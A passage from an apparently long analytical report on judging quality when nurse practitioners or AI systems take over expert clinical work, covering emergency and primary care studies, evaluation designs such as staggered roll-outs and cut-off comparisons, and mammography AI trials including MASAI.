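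Almost two-thirds of the $119 comes from the adjustment and only $43 from the bills. Adjustments of this kind usually predict each patient's cost from their age and recorded illnesses, so they depend on the quality of the records. If doctors record more of their patients' illnesses than nurses do, the doctors' patients will look sicker than they are, and the doctors will look cheaper than they are. The clinic's result may still be right, but the published figures don't show how much of the difference comes from care and how much from record-keeping.

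In *Nursing skill mix in European hospitals*, Aiken, Sloane and colleagues used discharge records and surveys of nurses and patients in six countries to examine whether patients did worse in hospitals where lower-level staff, such as nursing assistants, made up more of the nursing team. McKnight's, a trade publication, reports that the study covered more than 240 hospitals, and that each 10-point increase in the share of fully qualified nurses was associated with lower odds of death and fewer low ratings from patients.

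This is a plausible warning about substitution, since a qualified nurse may recognise a deteriorating patient sooner. But hospitals that can afford more qualified nurses may also have better equipment and more doctors. The surveys measured all hospitals at about the same time, so they do not show whether deaths rose after a hospital changed its staffing. The result gives a purchaser reason to check its own hospitals before and after a staffing change.

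Britain has had to decide on the role of physician associates, its equivalent of physician assistants, with much weaker evidence. Gillian Leng, who reviewed the role for the UK government in 2025, found that research on its safety and effectiveness was limited, generally of low quality and mixed in its results. She recommended that physician associates should not see patients who have no diagnosis yet, except under clearly defined national protocols. The trials of nurses mostly left these patients out, so her recommendation relies more on judgement about where mistakes are likely than on any measured rate of missed diagnoses.

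### Chance in the duty roster

A better comparison needs something that affects who treats a patient but is unrelated to how ill the patient is. Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, found this in the staffing of VA emergency departments. In December 2016, the VA began allowing nurse practitioners to work without a doctor's supervision. They analysed 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 departments between January 2017 and January 2020. The departments had 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 physicians, whereas several of the randomised trials had fewer than five of each. The *American Economic Review* published the study, originally a working paper, in 2026.

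In the raw figures, 0.8% of the nurse practitioners' patients had a preventable hospitalisation within 30 days, compared with 1.4% of the doctors' patients. A preventable hospitalisation is a hospital stay for a condition such as asthma or diabetes that good earlier care should usually have avoided. The nurse practitioners' patients also spent less time in the department (120 minutes, compared with 175), and their care cost less ($813, compared with $978). A manager who looked only at these averages would conclude that the nurse practitioners were faster, cheaper and safer.

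The nurse practitioners also had healthier patients, who were on average nearly two years younger, had fewer chronic conditions (3.2 against 3.7) and had spent less time in hospital over the previous year. Allowing only for the department and the time of the visit, their patients cost 30% less than the doctors'. When Chan and Chen also allowed for age, medical history, vital signs and diagnosis, the difference shrank to 10%. Since allowing for these recorded differences shrank the gap, allowing for unrecorded ones would probably shrink it further. The staff who assign patients to clinicians can tell a good deal from how a patient looks and talks, and little of that is recorded.

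Chan and Chen therefore, in effect, compared patients who came to the same department at similar times of the year, week and day, but on days when different numbers of nurse practitioners were on duty. Emergency departments usually set their rosters months in advance, before anyone knows who will fall ill. Departments in the sample had no nurse practitioner on duty on 38% of days, one on 47%, and two or more on the rest.

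Economists call the number on duty an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts who receives a treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. The calculation has two parts. Each extra nurse practitioner on duty raised a patient's chance of seeing one by 18.6 percentage points. It also raised the rate of preventable hospitalisation among all the patients, including those who saw a doctor, by 0.047 percentage points. If the extra nurse practitioner made a difference only to the patients who saw one as a result, those 18.6 in every 100 patients must account for the whole increase. Dividing one number by the other gives the effect on each of them:

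0.047 ÷ 0.186 ≈ 0.25 percentage points

There was about one extra hospital stay for every 400 patients who saw a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor, an increase equal to a fifth of the average rate of 1.23%.

### What the roster design assumes

The method works only if the roster changes who treats patients, which it clearly did, and if days with more nurse practitioners bring in the same kind of patients as other days. Chan and Chen could check the second condition for everything in the records. With each extra nurse practitioner, the patients' average age changed by 0.03 years and their predicted risk of death by 0.003 percentage points, both well within what chance could produce. When they repeated the analysis with 256 different combinations of patient characteristics, the estimates from the roster hardly changed, whereas those from ordinary comparisons changed a lot.

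The assumption most open to doubt is that the roster affected patients only through who treated them. Departments with an extra nurse practitioner had about a third of a doctor fewer on average, and nurse practitioners might have interrupted the remaining doctors to ask for help. If so, the doctors' patients would also have suffered, and the calculation would have overstated the harm from being treated by a nurse practitioner. To test this, the researchers looked at patients who arrived between 5 and 8 a.m., before nurse practitioners usually started work, and were still in the department when the shift began. These patients did no worse on days when nurse practitioners came in. The results also changed little when the researchers allowed for the number of patients, waiting times and total staffing.

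Finally, an extra nurse practitioner on duty must never make a patient less likely to see one. Nobody can check this for individual patients, but the chance of seeing a nurse practitioner rose with the number on duty in every group the researchers examined.

Even if all this holds, the estimate applies only to patients whose assignment to a nurse practitioner or a doctor depended on the roster. They were healthier than average, with a predicted 30-day risk of death of 0.9%, compared with 1.2% for all patients. Departments kept many of the sickest patients for doctors whatever the roster, so the study provides little evidence about how nurse practitioners would have treated them.

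### How the results changed direction

The table compares the three methods. The adjusted difference controls for everything in the records, and the roster estimate uses only chance variation in staffing.

| Outcome | Nurse practitioners' patients | Doctors' patients | Adjusted difference | Roster estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in department | 120 minutes | 175 minutes | 17% shorter | 11% longer |
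| Cost of the visit | $813 | $978 | 10% lower | 7% higher |
| Preventable hospitalisation | 0.75% | 1.39% | 0.07 points lower | 0.25 points higher |
| Death within 30 days | 0.63% | 1.44% | 0.21 points lower | 0.12 points lower (could be chance) |

For the first three outcomes, even careful adjustment using unusually rich records gave estimates in the wrong direction. A purchaser who relied on them would have replaced more doctors and expected quality to improve.

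The roster estimates are less precise than the ordinary comparisons because they discard all the variation that might reflect how ill patients were. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in preventable hospitalisations runs from almost nothing to nearly 0.5 percentage points, or from 1% to almost 40% of the average rate. The data are clearly inconsistent with the apparent advantage of nurse practitioners, but a true increase well below 20% is quite possible.

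The study is inconclusive on deaths. The interval runs from 0.34 percentage points fewer deaths under nurse practitioners to 0.11 points more, or from a 27% fall to a 9% rise relative to the average death rate of 1.25%. Even with 1.1 million visits, the researchers could not have ruled out a 5% rise in deaths.

Preventable hospitalisation is a useful outcome because it avoids part of the selective labels problem. A patient whom a clinician wrongly sends home may still be admitted to hospital within the month. This outcome can only reveal mistakes that soon lead to a hospital stay, and a month is far too short for most missed cancers.

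The nurse practitioners' decisions may explain why their care cost more. They asked for specialist advice 11% more often than doctors would have, and ordered 8% more CT scans and 7% more X-rays. They prescribed antibiotics more often, yet more of their patients came back with infections. They prescribed opioids less often, but their patients were about as likely as doctors' patients to develop an opioid problem. This is consistent with clinicians being less sure of their diagnoses and sensibly erring on the side of caution.

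The gap in length of stay was about half as large among clinicians who had seen many more cases of the same condition. But the gap in preventable hospitalisations did not narrow with experience, so a department that judged new staff by speed could wrongly conclude they had caught up.

### Lower wages, higher spending

Nurse practitioners earn about half as much as doctors, so they could be slower, order more tests and still save money. Chan and Chen estimated what would happen if nurse practitioners treated a quarter of all VA emergency patients in place of doctors. Spending on care would rise by $197 million a year, counting the visit, any admission that followed and preventable hospital stays in the next 30 days. If one nurse practitioner could do the work of one doctor, lower wages would offset about $68 million, leaving a net cost of $129 million, but if it took two, there would be no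 wage saving.

The net cost is uncertain. The interval around the $197 million runs from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million, mainly because hospital admissions are expensive and vary a lot. Subtracting the same $68 million in wages gives a net result between a saving of $84 million and a cost of $343 million. The estimate also leaves out costs after 30 days and any value placed on patients' health.

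Hospitals may still notice only the saving. Chan told Smith in an interview, *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, that health systems know what they pay their clinicians but might overlook the larger cost.

More staff can also shorten queues, which is worth paying for when there are too few doctors. In Chan and Chen's model of hiring extra nurse practitioners to reduce waiting, wages made up only about a tenth of the additional spending. The rest came from the tests, admissions and other care the nurse practitioners used, so a budget that covered only their salaries would be much too small.

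### Simple cases were cheaper to hand over but not safer

Chan and Chen divided patients into quarters by number of chronic conditions. Care by nurse practitioners cost about 3% more in the simplest quarter, a difference that may be due to chance, and 12% more in the most complex quarter. Giving nurse practitioners only the simplest quarter of cases would reduce the estimated net cost from $129 million to $29 million.

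But the increase in preventable hospitalisations was largest among the simplest cases:

| Patients, by number of chronic conditions | Change in cost of visit | Change in preventable hospitalisations (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest | +3% | +0.56 |
| Second quarter | +7% | +0.44 |
| Third quarter | +8% | +0.25 |
| Most | +12% | −0.51 |

The cost figure in the top row and the last two hospitalisation figures could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners used more resources on complex patients, and that the extra care prevented some later hospital stays. Among the most severe 5% of cases, nurse practitioners admitted many more patients than doctors would have, and later preventable hospitalisations fell by three percentage points. Nurse practitioners may have had less reason to be cautious with patients who seemed healthy.

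This matters for AI because purchasers often hand over low-risk cases first. These cases are cheap, the worst errors seem unlikely, and nobody is looking hard for a problem. If the same pattern held for AI, a purchaser who checked only the expensive, complex cases would find good quality and miss the decline in the low-risk ones. It may not hold, since an AI system may err for different reasons.

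Costs also vary more between individuals than between the two professions. A doctor one standard deviation costlier than the average doctor cost 21% more per case, and the equivalent figure for nurse practitioners was 22%. The average difference between the professions was 6.7%. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would therefore be less costly than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time. This figure compares spending per case, including later preventable hospital stays, and does not show how often nurse practitioners diagnose better than doctors.

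Departments made little use of these differences. Among both doctors and nurse practitioners, those who got better results at lower cost were not paid more or given harder cases. An AI system could be worse than the average expert and still better than many of the experts a purchaser employs. Whether patients are worse off with the AI depends on which expert they would otherwise have seen.

### A different result in primary care

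VA clinics also assign new primary care patients almost at random, giving each one to whichever clinician has room. Currie and Zhang (2022), in *Doing More with Less*, used this to study 802,777 male veterans who joined the system between 2005 and 2017, and 7,548 clinicians at 725 clinics. They scored each clinician by how often their patients went to hospital or an emergency department over three years. When estimating the effect on a patient, they left that patient out of the clinician's score, so that one patient's bad luck could not create a link between the score and the outcome.

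Patients whose clinician scored one standard deviation better on mental health were 3.8% less likely to die within three years. Doctors scored about 0.1 standard deviations worse than the cheaper nurse practitioners and physician assistants. By a rough conversion, this small difference means about 0.1 percentage points more preventable hospitalisations among doctors' patients, against an average of 2.5%.

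There are reasons for caution, some of which Currie and Zhang give. The VA may have chosen unusually good nurse practitioners to run primary care. The doctors' patients were also slightly older and slightly more likely to be diagnosed with heart disease at the start, so patients may not have been assigned perfectly evenly between the professions. And the comparison holds constant how many patients a clinician sees in a day, which a purchaser may intend to change.

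The study also found that better clinicians ordered fewer tests, made fewer referrals and saw their patients less often. They were hardly more likely to follow screening guidelines, and for some physical conditions they screened slightly less. A purchaser who judged quality by how often clinicians followed a checklist would have learned almost nothing about which patients would end up in hospital. Patients did not seem to notice much difference either. They stayed only about a week longer with a clinician who was one standard deviation better, compared with an average stay of 23 months.

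### Why both results can be right

Emergency and primary care require different skills, and a weakness in first diagnosis could do much more harm in an emergency department. An emergency patient is usually a stranger with an urgent, undiagnosed problem, and one clinician must decide within hours whether to send them home. In primary care a clinician can order a test, see the patient again in a month and change course. A VA primary care team also includes a registered nurse and other staff.

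Supervision may matter even more. Currie and Zhang write that all the clinicians had full authority to diagnose and prescribe. Chan and Chen note that most patients in their primary care study joined before December 2016, when the VA let nurse practitioners work without supervision, and that the rules had largely required a doctor's oversight until then. Both statements could be accurate, since a clinician can have the authority to prescribe while a doctor oversees the work. If so, that study, like most of the trials in the Cochrane reviews, mainly measured the work of nurses backed by a doctor, and the emergency study measured the work of nurses without that backing.

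Individual clinicians also varied much more than the professions did on average, so a health system that selects its nurse practitioners well can easily reverse a small average gap. A purchaser cannot use either study to predict how its own staff would perform.

Professional organisations objected to the emergency department findings soon after they appeared, and one statement called for a stronger "interprofessional approach" (*Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*). Supporters of independent practice argue that it closes gaps in access and eases the shortage of doctors (*Working Paper Claims Nurse Practitioners Have Lower Productivity Than Physicians*). The access argument is a good one, and Chan and Chen's results do not refute it, because their main estimates compare nurse practitioners with doctors. Where doctors are scarce, the alternative to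 a nurse practitioner may be a long wait or no care.

The findings may also not apply to other patients, periods or hospitals. About 90% of the patients were men, and the study covered the first three years of independent practice, when departments may still have been learning how to organise it. But VA emergency nurse practitioners were older than those elsewhere (51 on average, against 43) and probably more experienced, so the gap might be larger in other hospitals. Chan and Chen got similar results when they extended the analysis to 110 departments and 491 nurse practitioners. Chan told Smith that the findings might not apply to primary care, and that researchers should next compare nurses who work in teams with nurses who work independently.

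### Using staggered roll-outs to test AI

Buyers of AI can use similar designs, often at little cost, because they decide when the software starts, which cases it handles and what data they keep. In a difference-in-differences study, for example, a health service introduces AI in some clinics before others. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed in the clinics that switched, then subtract the change over the same period in clinics that had not yet switched.

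Suppose the first clinics to switch to AI diagnose 12 cancers late per 10,000 patients before the switch and 16 afterwards, while the rate in the clinics still waiting rises from 10 to 11. Comparing the two groups after the switch would suggest that AI caused five extra late diagnoses per 10,000, and comparing the first clinics before and after would suggest four. But the first clinics' rate was already higher by two, and the rate rose by one even in the clinics without AI, so the best estimate is three.

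This assumes that without AI the rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The assumption fails if managers give the software first to clinics where quality is already slipping, or where staff are most enthusiastic. Researchers can check whether the rates in the two groups moved together before the switch, although that does not prove they would have kept doing so. The case mix must also stay stable, but it may change if the new service attracts many healthy people.

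A service can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which clinics get the software first. Delaying the other clinics loses some savings, but a service that cannot install the software everywhere at once has to choose an order anyway. It must plan the random order before the roll-out, and the comparison lasts only while some clinics are waiting. If the roll-out takes six months, researchers can follow the patients from those months for years, but if the supplier installs a new version a year later, no clinics will still be relying on human judgement for comparison.

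### Using outages

When the software stops working, people decide the cases it would have decided. Researchers can compare these cases with ones that arrived at the same hour and weekday when the software was running. They can still do this long after the roll-out, when every clinic uses AI and no clinics without it remain for comparison.

Using outages as a natural experiment assumes that they are unrelated to the patients. A random fault at the supplier's data centre probably meets this condition, but a crash that happens when the hospital is unusually busy does not. Nothing else that affects care can fail at the same time, which rules out outages that also take down the hospital's patient records. The staff must also work roughly as they would if they did the job every day. During an outage they may rush, postpone difficult cases until the software returns, or be out of practice. If their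 skills have declined, the AI will look good next to them even if it is worse than the experts it replaced.

The practical obstacle is small numbers. A service with 100,000 cases a year whose software is unavailable 1% of the time would have 1,000 cases during outages, and only about ten of those people would have the condition. With the error rates from the earlier example, the experts would miss one of them and the AI would have missed one or two, which is too few to show a difference. But a supplier whose software handles five million cases a year would have 50,000 cases during outages, and the experts would miss about 50 where the AI would have missed about 75. Chance alone would probably not explain that difference. No single hospital can do this analysis, so purchasers would have to pool their data or require the supplier to share it.

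### Using the score at which AI decides alone

Many systems score each case and decide without a human on one side of a cut-off. For example, a tool might clear skin lesions with an estimated cancer risk below 2% and send the rest to a dermatologist. Lesions scored at 1.9% and 2.1% are almost the same, but the dermatologist sees only the second. If patients' later outcomes jump at the cut-off, the most likely reason is the difference in who decided. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

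If 2,000 patients fall just below the cut-off and 2,000 just above, with a true risk of 2% on both sides, about 40 people in each group have cancer. A dermatologist who misses 10% of cancers would find 36 of the 40 above the cut-off. The software sends everybody below it home, so all 40 patients with cancer in that group wait until it causes trouble or another doctor finds it. Researchers could detect a difference this large with a few thousand patients, far fewer than a trial of the whole service would need. The difference also gives the purchaser a direct estimate of the benefit of lowering the cut-off slightly.

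Researchers should measure harm from delay, such as cancers that doctors find at an advanced stage, and must follow the cleared patients for long enough to count them. The total number of cancers diagnosed can mislead. In the first months, records would show 36 cancers above the cut-off and hardly any below, which could make the cleared patients look healthier. After several years the totals might be about equal, which would suggest that nothing had gone wrong.

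The design assumes that patients on either side of the line are alike. That fails if staff who are worried about a patient retake the photograph until the score crosses the line. The design also assumes that nothing else changes at that score. If a higher score also brings a faster appointment, the study cannot separate the effect of the dermatologist from the effect of being seen sooner.

The result also applies only to cases near the cut-off. The comparison would not reveal a melanoma that the software scored at 0.1%, far from the cut-off, however many patients the researchers followed.

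## Trials of AI in place of a human reader

The hardest errors to find are cancers that the software scores as very unlikely. Researchers can find them by assigning people at random before anyone reads the images, then waiting to see who falls ill. Swedish researchers did this with 105,934 women in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. It is probably the best evidence so far on how quality changes when AI takes over part of an expert's work.

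### How MASAI divided the reading

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which the second reader found about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people. But a second reader doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace most of the second readings.

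Between April 2021 and December 2022, women at four sites in southwest Sweden came for screening as usual. After staff took the images, the computer archive randomly sent half of the examinations to be read by two radiologists and half to be read with AI. Neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew which group a woman was in. Only 172 women declined to take part.

In the AI group, Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists saw the score and, for examinations that scored 8 or more, could switch on marks around suspicious areas after first looking without them. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.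 They recalled only 39% of these women, so they were not simply following the software.

Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups, so one gifted reader could not skew the comparison, as one gifted nurse could have in Burlington. Working in both groups also kept the radiologists in practice at reading without AI. Radiologists in a service that always uses AI would lose that practice and might come to rely on the software more than the trial's radiologists did.

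### Why a detection rate cannot reveal misses

Researchers need only a few months to count the cancers that screening finds. Lång and colleagues counted them after the first 80,000 women, as a safety check. They could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in the existing programme. The actual rates were 6.1 with AI and 5.1 without. This check would have caught a severe drop in detection, but the trial might still have continued after a fall to 4 per 1,000, which would have meant missing about a fifth of the cancers.

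*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the full trial, radiologists with AI found 338 cancers and pairs of radiologists found 262. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI, with almost no increase in false alarms (772 compared with 765).

A higher detection rate in the AI group does not show that it missed fewer dangerous cancers, even though randomisation should give both groups about the same number of cancers. Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis. A new method could have a higher detection rate because it finds many more of these, while missing more of the dangerous ones.

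Earlier technology gives reasons to doubt that finding more cancers always means better screening. Lång and colleagues describe a study of older software that marks suspicious spots. After clinics introduced it, detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond where they began, rose by 34%, but detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Three-dimensional mammography (tomosynthesis) also finds more cancers, but nobody has convincingly shown that it reduces the number that appear between screenings. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, the overall detection rate would hide it.

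MASAI's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers over two years. If a reader wrongly clears a woman, she may feel a lump some months later and see a doctor, who orders a biopsy, and the diagnosis goes into the regional cancer registry. Researchers then match the registry against the list of women in the trial. Nobody involved needs to know how the software scored her mammogram, so counting interval cancers largely avoids the selective labels problem, at least for cancers that surface within the two years. That period covers the normal gap between screenings in Sweden, which is 18 months for women under 55 and two years for older women.

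Interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses, because some tumours grow quickly after a mammogram that was truly clear. Lång and colleagues report that only about 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. If readers overlooked 50% more of these visible cancers, total interval cancers would rise by only 10–15%. A missed tumour that grows slowly may also go unnoticed until the next screening, and so would not count as an interval cancer.

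### Results after two years

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) gives the main results. The table combines them with earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues and interval cancer numbers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

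| | Reading with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI than with two radiologists (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI-supported method met the non-inferiority margin because the upper confidence limit, an 18% increase, was below the 20% allowed. A 20% increase would have meant about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, which the researchers had weighed against the radiologists' time saved.

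MASAI passed narrowly. By a rough calculation, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21, above the margin. With so few interval cancers, a method exactly as good as two radiologists would have passed only about one time in four. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly half a million women, fewer than the 700,000 in the British trial. MASAI passed because the AI group had noticeably fewer interval cancers, although the difference could be due to chance. The data do not rule out even a 15% true increase in interval cancers with AI.

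Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But the AI group had 420 cancers in total and the control group had 355, even though randomisation should have made the numbers similar. Each extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even if it would never have harmed the woman. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement would have occurred without any fall in interval cancers.

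The 65 additional cancers may partly be due to chance. Some may be cancers that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis), and others may be ones that would otherwise have been found at the next screening. A second round of screening would help to separate these explanations, but MASAI followed the women through only one. If AI found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the second round, whereas overdiagnosis would not reduce the number.

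The types of cancer suggest that earlier detection explains much of the difference. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Each group had only three of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind least likely to become dangerous. There were 82 large tumours (over about 20 mm) in the AI group and 96 in the control group, counting those found at screening and between screenings. That difference could be chance, but it is harder to attribute to overdiagnosis, since a large tumour is less likely to be harmless. Given all these results, quality most likely improved somewhat while radiologists did 44% less reading.

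### What a purchaser cannot assume from MASAI

A radiologist read every image in MASAI, so the trial does not show how well the software would do alone. It also tested only one version of one product, with one make of mammography machine. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists had moderate to high experience and that the trial was confined to Sweden. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read an examination alone, so the results may not hold for a service that uses the same software but gives the single reading to junior staff.

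Waiting for interval cancers is also slow, and *The Lancet* published the results almost five years after the first woman joined. To keep up with changes in the software, the MASAI team plans to store the mammograms, run updated versions of the software on them and compare the results with the trial's outcomes. This should quickly reveal whether a new version misses cancers the old one flagged, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, which was a large part of what MASAI tested.

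Many Swedish regions had already begun to use AI in screening when Lund University announced the final results. They had evidence on detection and workload by then, but not on interval cancers. Their decision now looks reasonable, but if misses had increased, they would have found out only after changing their services.

### Removing more of the human work

The ScreenTrustCAD study at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm tested AI as a full replacement for one of the two readers. Two radiologists and an AI system from the Korean company Lunit independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged an image, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Because all three had read every mammogram, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) could report which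 cancers each combination of readers would have found.

The two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist plus AI found 261, and the AI alone found 246. The non-inferiority margin was a 15% fall in the number of cancers found, because an earlier study had found a gap of that size in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists. This is generous, since it allows as large a loss as replacing some of the best readers with some of the worst would cause. But the results were well inside the margin. Even for AI alone, the confidence interval ran from 7% fewer cancers to 4% more.

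AI alone and two radiologists found similar numbers of cancers, but not always in the same women. All three readers together found 269 cancers. The AI flagged 19 that both radiologists had missed, and it missed 23 that at least one radiologist had flagged. The totals therefore differ by only four, but 42 women had a cancer that one method would have found and the other would have missed.

Because every woman receives every kind of reading, this paired design needs fewer women than a randomised trial and measures such disagreements directly. But it counts only cancers that at least one of the three readers flagged. It also cannot compare interval cancers, as Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge, because every woman had the benefit of all three readers. The hospital has since replaced one of its two human readers with the AI, according to a Lunit announcement reported by Imaging Technology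 News (2024).

The AITIC study of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, went further by testing a strategy in which no radiologist reads the low-risk images. Two radiologists read the rest with help from Transpara, the software also used in MASAI. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that this strategy reduced the radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

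The recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. Allegretto describes this as non-inferior, but the summary from France's Institut national du cancer reports that the 14.8% relative rise (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%) failed the non-inferiority test. The service would recall about seven more women for each additional cancer detected, whereas in MASAI 83 more recalls came with 76 more cancers. The extra cancers and recalls came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, detection and recall stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%.

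| Strategy | First reading by humans | Reading saved | Cancers found | Women recalled | Interval cancers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist, or two for the highest scores | 44% | 29% more | 8% more (could be chance) | Yes, over two years |
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI and one radiologist | One radiologist | 50% | 4% more | 4% fewer | No |
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone | None | 100% | 2% fewer (could be chance) | 47% fewer | No |
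| AITIC | None for low-risk images, two radiologists for the rest | 64% | 15% more | 15% more | No |

Each row compares a strategy with two radiologists. For ScreenTrustCAD, the saving in the third column doesn't count the discussions of flagged images. The results don't show which product is best, because the studies used different workflows. The 2026 review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculated an average detection rate across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but for the same reason advised readers not to use it.

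### Who would find a cancer in an unread image

If no human reads a mammogram, the woman herself will often be the first to find a cancer the software missed, when she notices a lump or another change, which may be months or more than a year later. Otherwise, the next chance to find it is her next mammogram, after 18 months to two years in Sweden and usually three years in England. The same software may read that one too, and it would have to score the tumour higher than before to flag it.

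ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* reports that every examination in AITIC also went through standard double reading, so two radiologists could catch a cancer that the software had cleared. That is the right way to run such a study, but a hospital that adopts the strategy to save work will remove those readings. Many of the nurse trials had the same limitation, since a doctor was on hand to help.

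MASAI gives an idea of how many cancers a service might leave in unread images. Among the first 80,000 women, 30,464 in the AI group had scores from 1 to 7. Radiologists recalled 259 of them and found six cancers. If nobody had read these images, the service would have saved about two-thirds of its remaining readings and spared 253 women a false alarm. It would have lost at most six of the 244 cancers that screening found in the AI group. (Some women come back because they report a lump, and a service could still ask about symptoms.)

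Many purchasers would accept that trade, but six may be too low. The radiologists knew that these images had low scores, which Lång and colleagues expected to make them less likely to recall a woman. A reader who expects to find nothing may overlook a faint sign. Earlier studies of the same software version also found that only 45% of interval cancers had received a score of 10, so more than half had lower scores. Some of those tumours were probably not yet visible.

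The cut-off also determines how many cancers go unread. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification of normal exams with artificial intelligence?* (2019) describes a test on 2,652 stored examinations, 653 of them with cancer. When the software cleared every examination that scored 5 or below, the radiologists' work fell by 47%, but 7% of the cancers went unread. A cut-off of 2 left 1% of the cancers unread and reduced the work by 17%.

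The length of follow-up affects how many of these misses researchers see. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of Google's software on 115,973 old NHS mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7%, and the software had 54.1%. The Swedish radiologists, reading in pairs, had a sensitivity of 73.8%, but the British ones are unlikely to be that much worse. One reader finds fewer cancers than two, and longer follow-up reveals more cancers that the readers had passed. The software flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which matches the estimate that 20–30% were visible earlier.

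### Trials of AI acting alone in other tasks

AI judgements can be checked sooner in colonoscopy than in breast screening, because laboratory results are available soon after the procedure, without years of follow-up. Djinbachian and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which either the software alone or a doctor using it judged what kind of polyp (a growth in the bowel) a patient had. They compared these judgements with laboratory examination of the tissue, and checked whether each method recommended the same date for the next colonoscopy as the laboratory result would have.

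*The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* (2026) reports that the software alone was non-inferior but that overall accuracy was limited. The review points out that matching a mediocre comparator does not make the software safe enough to use. The main reason to judge polyps by eye is to avoid sending them to a laboratory or to leave harmless ones in place, but a hospital that does either loses the laboratory test that would show its errors.

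AI that works without a doctor has a longer history in diabetic eye screening. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) describes the first major trial, in which a system called IDx-DR examined 900 patients in primary care offices. IDx-DR detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. ACCESS, a later randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues, tested AI in young people with diabetes and found that with AI, 100% completed their screening.

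An AI system can improve care even when it is less accurate than the specialist it replaces, if many people would otherwise not be examined. Suppose that 1,000 people have diabetic eye disease and that only half of them ever see a specialist, who never misses a case. The specialist would find 500 of them. A system as accurate as IDx-DR that examined everybody would miss about one in eight but still find about 870.

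But completion is a weak measure of quality, because it is determined on the day of the test, without following up the patient's sight. The rate would still be 100% if the software misjudged half of the eyes. Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, argues that trials should assess the whole course of care and set out in advance how they will handle follow-up, system failures and changes to the model. MASAI did some of this. When the software failed to analyse 342 women's mammograms, radiologists read them in the standard way, as a hospital would have to, and the researchers still counted these women in the AI group.

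MASAI's choice of outcome mattered even more, because a cancer that the software had scored as low risk could still be counted if the woman developed symptoms and a laboratory confirmed the disease. The trial could therefore provide good evidence that a service with much less human reading was at least as good as the old one and probably better. If the AI had made screening much worse, the count would probably have revealed it.

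## Satisfaction scores and rates of agreement with experts

The MASAI trial took almost five years to show how many cancers its readers had missed. Few purchasers can wait that long, so most rely on satisfaction scores from patients or customers and on the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the AI and a human expert reach the same decision. Both cost very little to collect. A website can ask every user for a rating at the end of a session, and if a doctor already has to approve the AI's recommendations, the purchaser can calculate the agreement rate from the approval records.

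Satisfaction and agreement with experts can both be measured even when the correct answer never becomes known, so a purchaser can have a figure for every case and still know little about what was missed.

### What patients' ratings measure

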